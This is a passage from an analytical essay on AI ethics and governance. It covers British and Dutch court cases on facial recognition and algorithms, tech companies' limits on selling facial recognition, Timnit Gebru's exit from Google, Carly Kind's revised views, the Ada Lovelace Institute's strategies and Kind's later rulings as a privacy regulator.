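On the equality ground, the judges considered a police officer's review of 290 alerts, of which 208 were false. Among the alerts for women, 84 of 102 were false (82%), compared with 124 of 188 for men (66%). The officer said he saw no bias. The judges replied that his figures covered only people who had triggered an alert, and that he would need to know who else had walked past. If equal numbers of men and women passed the cameras, for example, men had the higher false positive rate, although an alert for a woman was more likely to be wrong.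 The police could not find out who had passed because the system deleted the data of everyone it didn't match, which the judges considered a crucial privacy safeguard. The manufacturer also would not release details of its training data. The judges did not find that the software was biased, but they held that the force could not leave the question to its supplier.

Kind says the court ruled police use of facial recognition unlawful and "called for a new legal framework". The first claim is right about South Wales under the rules of the time, but too broad if read as a ban on police use of the technology. The second is wrong. The Court of Appeal found the existing framework insufficient, but wrote that the choice between national and local rules "is not a matter for this Court", and that a force's own published policies could be enough. The statement that "there needs to be a clear legal framework"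 came from the privacy regulator, the ICO (2020). A barrister's commentary, Deka Chambers' *Judgment in Bridges* (2020), called the outcome a narrow victory for Bridges.

The police response supports that. The College of Policing issued national guidance on watchlists and locations in 2022, and forces went back to scanning crowds. British police now scan far more faces than they did when Bridges sued. The National Physical Laboratory tested the software for the London and South Wales forces and in 2023 reported no statistically significant difference in false matches by race or sex at the settings the forces used. In August 2025 the Home Office announced ten more camera vans for seven forces, and in January 2026 it announced plans for a fleet of 50. It opened a consultation on a dedicated law only in December 2025, more than five years after the court ruled for Bridges.

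### The companies' limits on sales

Three American companies announced limits on facial recognition within a few days of one another in June 2020, during the protests over George Floyd's murder. Kind names IBM and Amazon and calls their limits "voluntary moratoria". AI Business (2021) describes how the terms differed. IBM left the market for "general purpose" facial recognition rather than pausing sales. Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to the police until the government regulated it. Amazon stopped police use of its product, Rekognition, for one year to give Congress time to pass a law.

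Fortune (2020) reported that Amazon kept selling to other customers, and quoted Evan Greer of the campaign group Fight for the Future calling the pause "nothing more than a public relations stunt". Greer predicted that Amazon would spend the year making its software more accurate and then lobby for weak rules. Congress passed no rules. Courthouse News reported that Amazon extended the moratorium "until further notice" in May 2021 without elaborating. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2021) responded that police use posed the same threats as a year earlier.

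Greer's forecast was too pessimistic about the pause itself. In early 2024, after a federal inventory showed that the FBI was starting a project with Rekognition, Amazon said its moratorium was still in place. It said the ban covered police departments that compare faces in criminal investigations, which is narrower than it sounded in 2020. Microsoft has kept its ban on American police departments in the terms of its face recognition service, and in 2024 it added a similar ban for the OpenAI models it sells. IBM's position is harder to judge. In 2023 The Verge and Liberty Investigates revealed that IBM had signed a contract worth about £55 million to build a biometrics platform for the British Home Office, including face matching. IBM replied that the platform was not general-purpose facial recognition and did not support mass surveillance.

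The promises have mostly lasted, partly because each company decides what its own promise covers. They also never applied to other companies. South Wales Police used software from the Japanese company NEC, and American police forces could buy from specialists such as Clearview AI.

### Ethics or existing law

The last of the British cases concerned a "streaming tool" that the Home Office had used for years to sort visa applications, partly by nationality. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants and Foxglove, a nonprofit of technology lawyers, challenged it as discriminatory under the Equality Act and irrational under common law, according to the UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020). On 3 August 2020 the Home Office agreed to stop using the tool, though it told the BBC that it did not accept Foxglove's description of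 it as "speedy boarding for white people". It promised equality and data protection assessments and a redesign by 30 October, as Statewatch's *Threat of legal challenge forces Home Office to abandon racist visa algorithm* (2020) reported. The claimants got what they wanted, but because no court heard the case, it set no precedent for challenging later tools.

Only the SyRI and Bridges cases produced rulings that bound a government, and officials in both countries continued similar work under other rules. The exam protest had no legal force but got the most complete result, probably because the government could undo the harm in a day and hundreds of thousands of families could see it on a single sheet of paper, whereas someone flagged by SyRI might never have found out.

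The two court cases don't look like a new kind of AI ethics. The judges applied a human rights convention from 1950, data protection law and an equality duty that stems from the inquiry into the police's handling of Stephen Lawrence's murder. The claimants were jurists, privacy campaigners and trade unionists, the kinds of people who had sued governments over databases for decades. Kind's other British examples include one body with "ethics" in its name, a West Midlands police committee that argued against a tool for predicting violence but could only advise.

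Both courts also accepted that the government could use such a system, given better rules. Kind would not have liked that answer to the question she cares about most, which is whether anyone should use one at all. In Bridges, the police's duties included checking the software for bias, which is the work of the computer scientists whom she wanted the field to move beyond.

Kind could fairly reply that a victory under old statutes is what she was asking for, since she complained that the first wave put ethics before law and lists litigation among the third wave's methods. Transparency is the most common word in the principles documents, but it changed nothing at SyRI until a judge treated it as a legal requirement. Someone also has to invoke the law. The equality duty applied to South Wales Police from the first day of its trial in 2017, but the force did not look into the software's possible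 bias until Liberty took the case and a computer scientist explained how training data can skew results. In September 2019 the lower court found "an air of unreality" in the complaint. Eleven months later, under the same law, the Court of Appeal called it "a serious issue of public concern". The appeal judges gave ordinary legal reasons for overturning the decision, but campaigners and researchers had helped to bring the issue before them.

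The lawsuits are further evidence that Kind dated the third wave too late, since the SyRI coalition and Bridges both went to court in 2018.

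## Kind's second thoughts and the institute's agenda

On 2 December 2020, a little over three months after Kind's essay appeared, Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, announced on Twitter that the company had forced her out. Kind had praised Gebru in August for campaigning against facial recognition. Gebru's departure led Kind to reconsider what she had written about computer scientists who work on fairness inside large companies.

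### Gebru's departure from Google

The dispute began with a paper on large language models, AI systems trained on enormous amounts of text. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) summarizes a draft supplied by the linguist Emily Bender, one of its six authors. The six, four of whom worked at Google, argued that training such models uses a lot of energy and favors wealthy organizations, that nobody can properly document or audit data sets of that size, and that the models draw research effort away from alternatives. They also warned that people could use the models' fluent text to deceive others.

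Simonite (2021) reports in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* that the paper had passed Google's internal review and been submitted to a conference when an executive, Megan Kacholia, told Gebru to retract it or remove the Google team's names. Gebru's manager had a document listing the objections, but Kacholia had told him to read it to Gebru rather than send it. On 1 December Gebru offered to remove her own name if Google told her who had reviewed the paper and how, and set up a more transparent process for future research. Otherwise, she said, she would leave once she had time to prepare her team. She also wrote to an email list for women at Google's AI lab, accusing the company of "silencing marginalized voices". According to Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*, she advised her colleagues to stop writing their documents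 "because it doesn't make a difference".

Kacholia rejected the offer the next day. She wrote that Gebru's employment should end "faster than your email reflects" and that parts of the message to the list were inconsistent with what Google expected of a manager. Google says Gebru resigned, and Gebru says Google fired her. Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI, told staff that the paper fell short of the company's standard because it ignored recent work on making the models more efficient and less biased. He also said the authors had given reviewers only a day. MIT Technology Review points out that the draft had 128 references and mentioned some research of this kind, though it argued that such efforts were not enough. Another Google researcher, Nicolas Le Roux, said the company had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review.

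Both sides rely on the same emails. Gebru said she would leave at a later date if Google refused her conditions, but Google ended her employment at once, partly because of what she had written to colleagues. Most people would call that a dismissal. It is less certain that she lost her job over the paper alone, since a manager at any company takes a risk by giving her employer an ultimatum and telling colleagues their work is pointless. Google fired the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, in February 2021, saying she had taken confidential documents. Simonite's sources inside the company said Mitchell had been retrieving her notes on incidents of alleged discrimination.

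### What Kind withdrew

Kind responded in an article that VentureBeat published on 19 December 2020. She called the vision in her August essay "at best, an overly simplistic vision, and at worst, a naive one", but she withdrew less than this suggests. In August she had accused the second wave of letting large companies co-opt well-meaning computer scientists. She now wrote that she had seen "only co-option" and had overlooked the researchers who challenge their employers from within, many of them members of minorities. She had also assumed that technical work narrows the debate, but now thought it could undermine the assumptions behind unethical technology.

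Gebru's paper is a good example of this, although Kind doesn't work it through. The complaint that a data set is too large to document is technical, and an engineer could answer it by documenting the data better. Gebru and her co-authors drew a more radical conclusion, that relying on such data sets is inherently risky. This raises the question Kind cared about in August, whether anyone should build the system at all.

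Kind did not withdraw her complaint about structural injustice, her view that a few companies have too much power, or her doubts about fairness tools as a corporate remedy. She also did not revise her history of the three waves, which Burr and Leslie would attack the following year. Google's conduct could even support her original charge, since the company had hired a critic, taken credit for employing her, and got rid of her when her criticism became inconvenient. Kind acknowledges the difficulty, writing that it matters little what "ethical AI" means to people like her unless it also means something to the most powerful companies.

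Her description of ethics changed more. In August she had objected that the first wave put ethics before law. In December she listed principles and guidelines among the useful tools, along with moral philosophy, risk assessments and audits, and described ethics as "a placeholder" for regulation or "a complement to it". A placeholder is needed only until regulation arrives, and it can do harm if a company cites it as a reason to delay the law. Ethics as a complement would remain useful afterwards, for instance by helping a laboratory decide which lawful research to avoid. Kind wants companies to have ethics reviews "with teeth", backed by senior managers, but in the Gebru affair senior managers used their power against the critic.

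Kind also cites a survey of 24 people who worked on AI ethics in companies. They reported that their employers measured them on productivity and revenue and placed little value on the harm they prevented. Some said they risked retaliation for raising concerns, and some ethics teams could not get access to projects that needed their attention. Twenty-four interviews are too few to show how common these problems are, but they suggest that Google was not the only company with them. Such problems also explain how a company can have a sincere ethics team that changes very little, even if nobody intended ethics washing.

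Kind's solution was to change the market. She argued that a few companies control the data that AI research depends on, and that customers with more choice might prefer products they trust, which would give companies a reason to invest in ethics. She therefore expected regulation and competition reform to be the most important instruments of ethical AI in 2021. The argument works best where the customer is also the person at risk. When a welfare office buys a fraud detection system, the people it investigates can't choose a different one, and more competition among vendors might only get the office a cheaper system. Kind conceded that competition reform would not solve every problem. She also asked for whistleblower protection for ethics researchers, training for regulators, documentation requirements, audits and inspections.

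Kind was right about where regulation was heading, but it took longer than she expected. The European proposals she mentioned became the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act in 2022, and Britain passed its Online Safety Act in 2023. In September 2025 an American judge, who had earlier found that Google held an illegal monopoly in search, ordered it to share some search data with competitors, and Google appealed.

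### Three strategies

The Ada Lovelace Institute's strategies show no break after 2020, which suggests that the August essay did not set a new course for it. *Our Strategy 2019–2020*, published in March 2020, already warned that data and AI would "create significant power imbalances" unless people designed and governed them with social justice in mind. The institute expected change to come from researchers, companies, regulators, and the collective action of tech workers and consumers. It had also planned a review of biometrics law, research on algorithm audits and work on the carbon footprint of AI.

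The Ada Lovelace Institute's next two plans were *Strategy 2021–24*, written while Kind was director, and *Strategy 2025–28*, introduced by her successor, Gaia Marcus.

| | 2019–2020 | 2021–24 | 2025–28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Benefits should not go to "a powerful few" | A goal to "rebalance power" through audits, impact assessments, oversight bodies and law | An objective to study how to redistribute power and opportunity |
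| Justice | Social justice as the standard for technology; a research network on "just AI" | A goal to investigate inequalities caused by data and AI; fellowships on racial justice | Fair distribution of benefits; attention to the most vulnerable users of public services |
| Ethics and principles | Four values: agency, solidarity, equity and diversity | A goal to help build the field of "AI ethics" | Research into what "AI in the public interest" means and where people draw red lines |
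| Regulation | Influence new laws and the enforcement of old ones | Get accountability mechanisms into British and foreign regulation | Give those best able to manage risks an incentive to do so; resist deregulation |

The institute was therefore already using the language of power before Kind's essay. Afterwards it mainly became more specific about tools, which fits her December article at least as well as her August one. It also kept some of what she had treated as past. Its four values of 2020 resemble a short list of principles, and in 2021 it still wanted to build up the field of AI ethics, a year after Kind had described that field's early work as too general to be useful.

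The institute also used fewer of the third wave's methods than Kind recommended. It surveyed the public, convened panels of citizens and experts, and advised governments, but none of the three strategies commits it to lawsuits or protests. It has reasons to leave those to others, since it wants ministers and the NHS to take its advice. Kind's essay therefore described a wider movement, in which her own organization did research and policy work.

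### JUST AI

The clearest forerunner of the essay is JUST AI (Joining Up Society and Technology in AI), a network of researchers directed by Alison Powell of the London School of Economics (LSE). The institute and Britain's Arts and Humanities Research Council set it up in 2019, according to Research Live's *New funding for racial justice AI and data projects*. Introducing the network, Powell wrote that the world had just been through "the Year of the AI Ethics Framework" and that attention to high-level principles "squeezes out justice", which is also Kind's case against the first wave. The term "just AI", which Kind's essay reported as a new alternative to "ethical AI", was already in use at her institute.

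Powell's team mapped the field from thousands of papers, using co-authorship, workplaces and keywords. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Call for proposals* (2020) reports an early finding that the most cited British papers on AI ethics were by White scholars and relied mainly on European and North American philosophy. Powell's *JUST AI* (2021) adds that a small group of papers on "data justice" had little connection with the work on justice inside AI ethics, and that only a few authors linked the two. A citation map can miss influence that people don't acknowledge in footnotes, and Powell stresses that no map is complete. Still, the result casts some doubt on the claim that a justice-centered wave was superseding the others, because many of the people writing about justice were apparently part of a separate discussion.

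The institute issued the call on 10 August 2020, two weeks before the essay, offering at least four grants of £10,000 for work on racial justice. It received 98 proposals. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Announcing the four JUST AI AHRC-funded Fellowships to address racial justice* (2020) names five fellows on four projects. Yasmine Boudiaf planned an online document on data practices, written with groups that had resisted data extraction. Irene Fubara-Manuel would look for anti-racist alternatives to migration algorithms such as the visa streaming tool that the Home Office had just abandoned. Erinma Ochu and Caroline Ward proposed to re-enact the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where AI got its name, as part of a reading group on decolonizing AI. Sarah Chander would draw together the policy lessons.

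These projects paid people whom the field had overlooked, which answered a criticism Kind made of the field and of her own panel at CogX. They were also small, and the £40,000 came from the research council. An essay, an artwork or a policy paper rarely leads to a traceable change in the law. Chander's work led to a piece on making policy "through an anti-racist and creative practice lens", which is more about who should write policy than which policy to adopt. Powell later cited other results, including a continuing research program on disability and AI that grew out of one of the network's working groups.

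The Ada Lovelace Institute had expected the fellowships to run from October 2020 to April 2021, but its *A co-produced evaluation of the JUST AI fellowship programme* (2021) gave December 2021 as the end of the first round. The institute was then looking for an independent evaluator to examine how it had selected and supported the fellows, and what the program had done for them. JUST AI moved to the LSE in 2022. The institute has not explained the move, except to write that the pilot had taught it about "the challenges and approaches to funding and hosting fellowship programmes". That may hint at difficulties, but the reason may also have been administrative, since Powell worked at the LSE, which had delivered the network with the institute from the start. In *Four ways to feminist research praxis*, Powell later drew on the network to criticize institutional structures. She argued for giving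 resources to less connected people and for sustaining radical groups even when they bring no short-term benefit.

### Audits and impact assessments

The institute's work on accountability tools also began before the essay. In *Examining the Black Box*, published in April 2020 with DataKind UK, a charity of volunteer data scientists, it tried to sort out what people meant by "audit" and "impact assessment". It distinguished four activities:

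- In a bias audit, researchers test a system for unequal treatment, often from outside and without the company's help.
- In a regulatory inspection, a regulator or professional auditor checks whether a system complies with the law, which usually requires access to the company's data, code and staff.
- In an algorithmic risk assessment, an organization considers a system's likely effects on society before using it.
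- In an algorithmic impact evaluation, researchers study the effects after people have started using it.

The distinctions matter because a company can pass one of these checks and fail another. ProPublica's study of COMPAS, for example, was a bias audit and could not establish whether judges made better or worse decisions when they had the scores.

The institute then designed an impact assessment for a national collection of medical images that the NHS was planning, which companies and researchers could use to train AI. The NHS AI Lab, a unit of the English health service, funded the work. Under the institute's proposal of February 2022, a team that wanted the images would first write down the benefits and harms it could foresee and who might be harmed. The NHS would screen the application. The team would then discuss its project with patients and members of the public at a workshop, and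 revise its assessment in response. A data access committee would read the revised assessment and decide whether to release the images. The NHS would publish the assessment, and the team would update it as the project changed.

This design avoids the main weakness of voluntary principles, because a developer who skips the assessment doesn't get the data. The assessment also happens early enough to partly answer Burr and Leslie's objection that audits come too late. However, it covers only projects that need data from that gatekeeper, and a committee under pressure to support innovation could approve a weak assessment. The government announced in 2022 that the NHS would pilot the process. A pilot is not yet routine use, and published assessments from developers would be better evidence that the process had changed any product.

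The broader idea has done better in legislation. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to undergo independent annual audits, and its AI Act requires many public bodies to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before using it. In its strategy, the Ada Lovelace Institute lists the AI Act among the areas it has influenced, but many organizations lobbied over that law, and it is hard to say how much any one of them contributed. The institute also complains there of "a lack of publicly available evaluations" and says there is often too little evidence to know whether AI systems work as intended. Four years earlier it had hoped that public bodies would adopt good practice in auditing, so by its own account much of that work remained.

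### Proposals for new laws

The institute did not get everything it asked for on biometrics. It commissioned the barrister Matthew Ryder to review the law in England and Wales, and in June 2022 he concluded that the existing rules were fragmented and unclear. He called for new legislation, a binding code for live facial recognition, and a suspension of its use in public until such a code was in place. In *Countermeasures*, published at the same time, the institute also argued for a comprehensive law and an independent regulator. It had also spent a year consulting a panel of 50 members of the public about what they would accept.

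Governments of both main parties let the police continue. Ryder had asked Parliament for a measure that the Court of Appeal had declined to order in the Bridges case. His review is probably the closest the institute came to the bans and moratoria that Kind had praised.

In *Regulate to innovate* (2021), the institute argued that Britain's ambitions for an AI industry required clear rules and regulators with enough money and power to apply them. The government's white paper of March 2023 instead gave existing regulators five principles to interpret, including fairness and transparency, without backing them with a new statute. This improved on a company's list of values because regulators could use their existing powers. But it repeated much of what Kind had disliked about the first wave, which she says began seven years earlier.

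The most ambitious of these reports was *Rethinking data and rebalancing digital power* (2022), by a group of experts the Ada Lovelace Institute had convened to consider the future of data regulation. It proposed making digital services work with one another, so that people could leave a dominant platform without losing their contacts. It also proposed taking control of data away from the largest companies, creating noncommercial institutions to manage it, and giving the public a part in making technology policy. The EU had already adopted part of the first proposal in the Digital Markets Act, which obliges the biggest messaging services to work with smaller rivals that ask. Otherwise, power shifted further toward the largest companies. In 2025 the institute described an "extreme concentration of market power" and warned that governments were reopening protections they had already agreed.

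### Kind as a regulator

Kind became Australia's Privacy Commissioner in February 2024 and could now find that a company had broken the law, a power she had lacked at the institute. In November 2024 she ruled against Bunnings, a hardware chain that had scanned the faces of everyone entering more than 60 shops and compared them with a list of people it considered a threat. In September 2025 she ruled against Kmart, which had used facial recognition in 28 stores to catch refund fraud. In both cases she objected that the company had collected sensitive information about a great many innocent customers, without their consent, to find a few offenders. Making the technology more accurate would not have met her objection. Bunnings asked the Administrative Review Tribunal to review the decision, and in February 2026 the tribunal decided that the company had been entitled to use the technology against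 serious crime and violence in its stores. The tribunal upheld Kind's finding that Bunnings had not properly told customers about it, so the result was split on much the same points as in Bridges's case in Cardiff.
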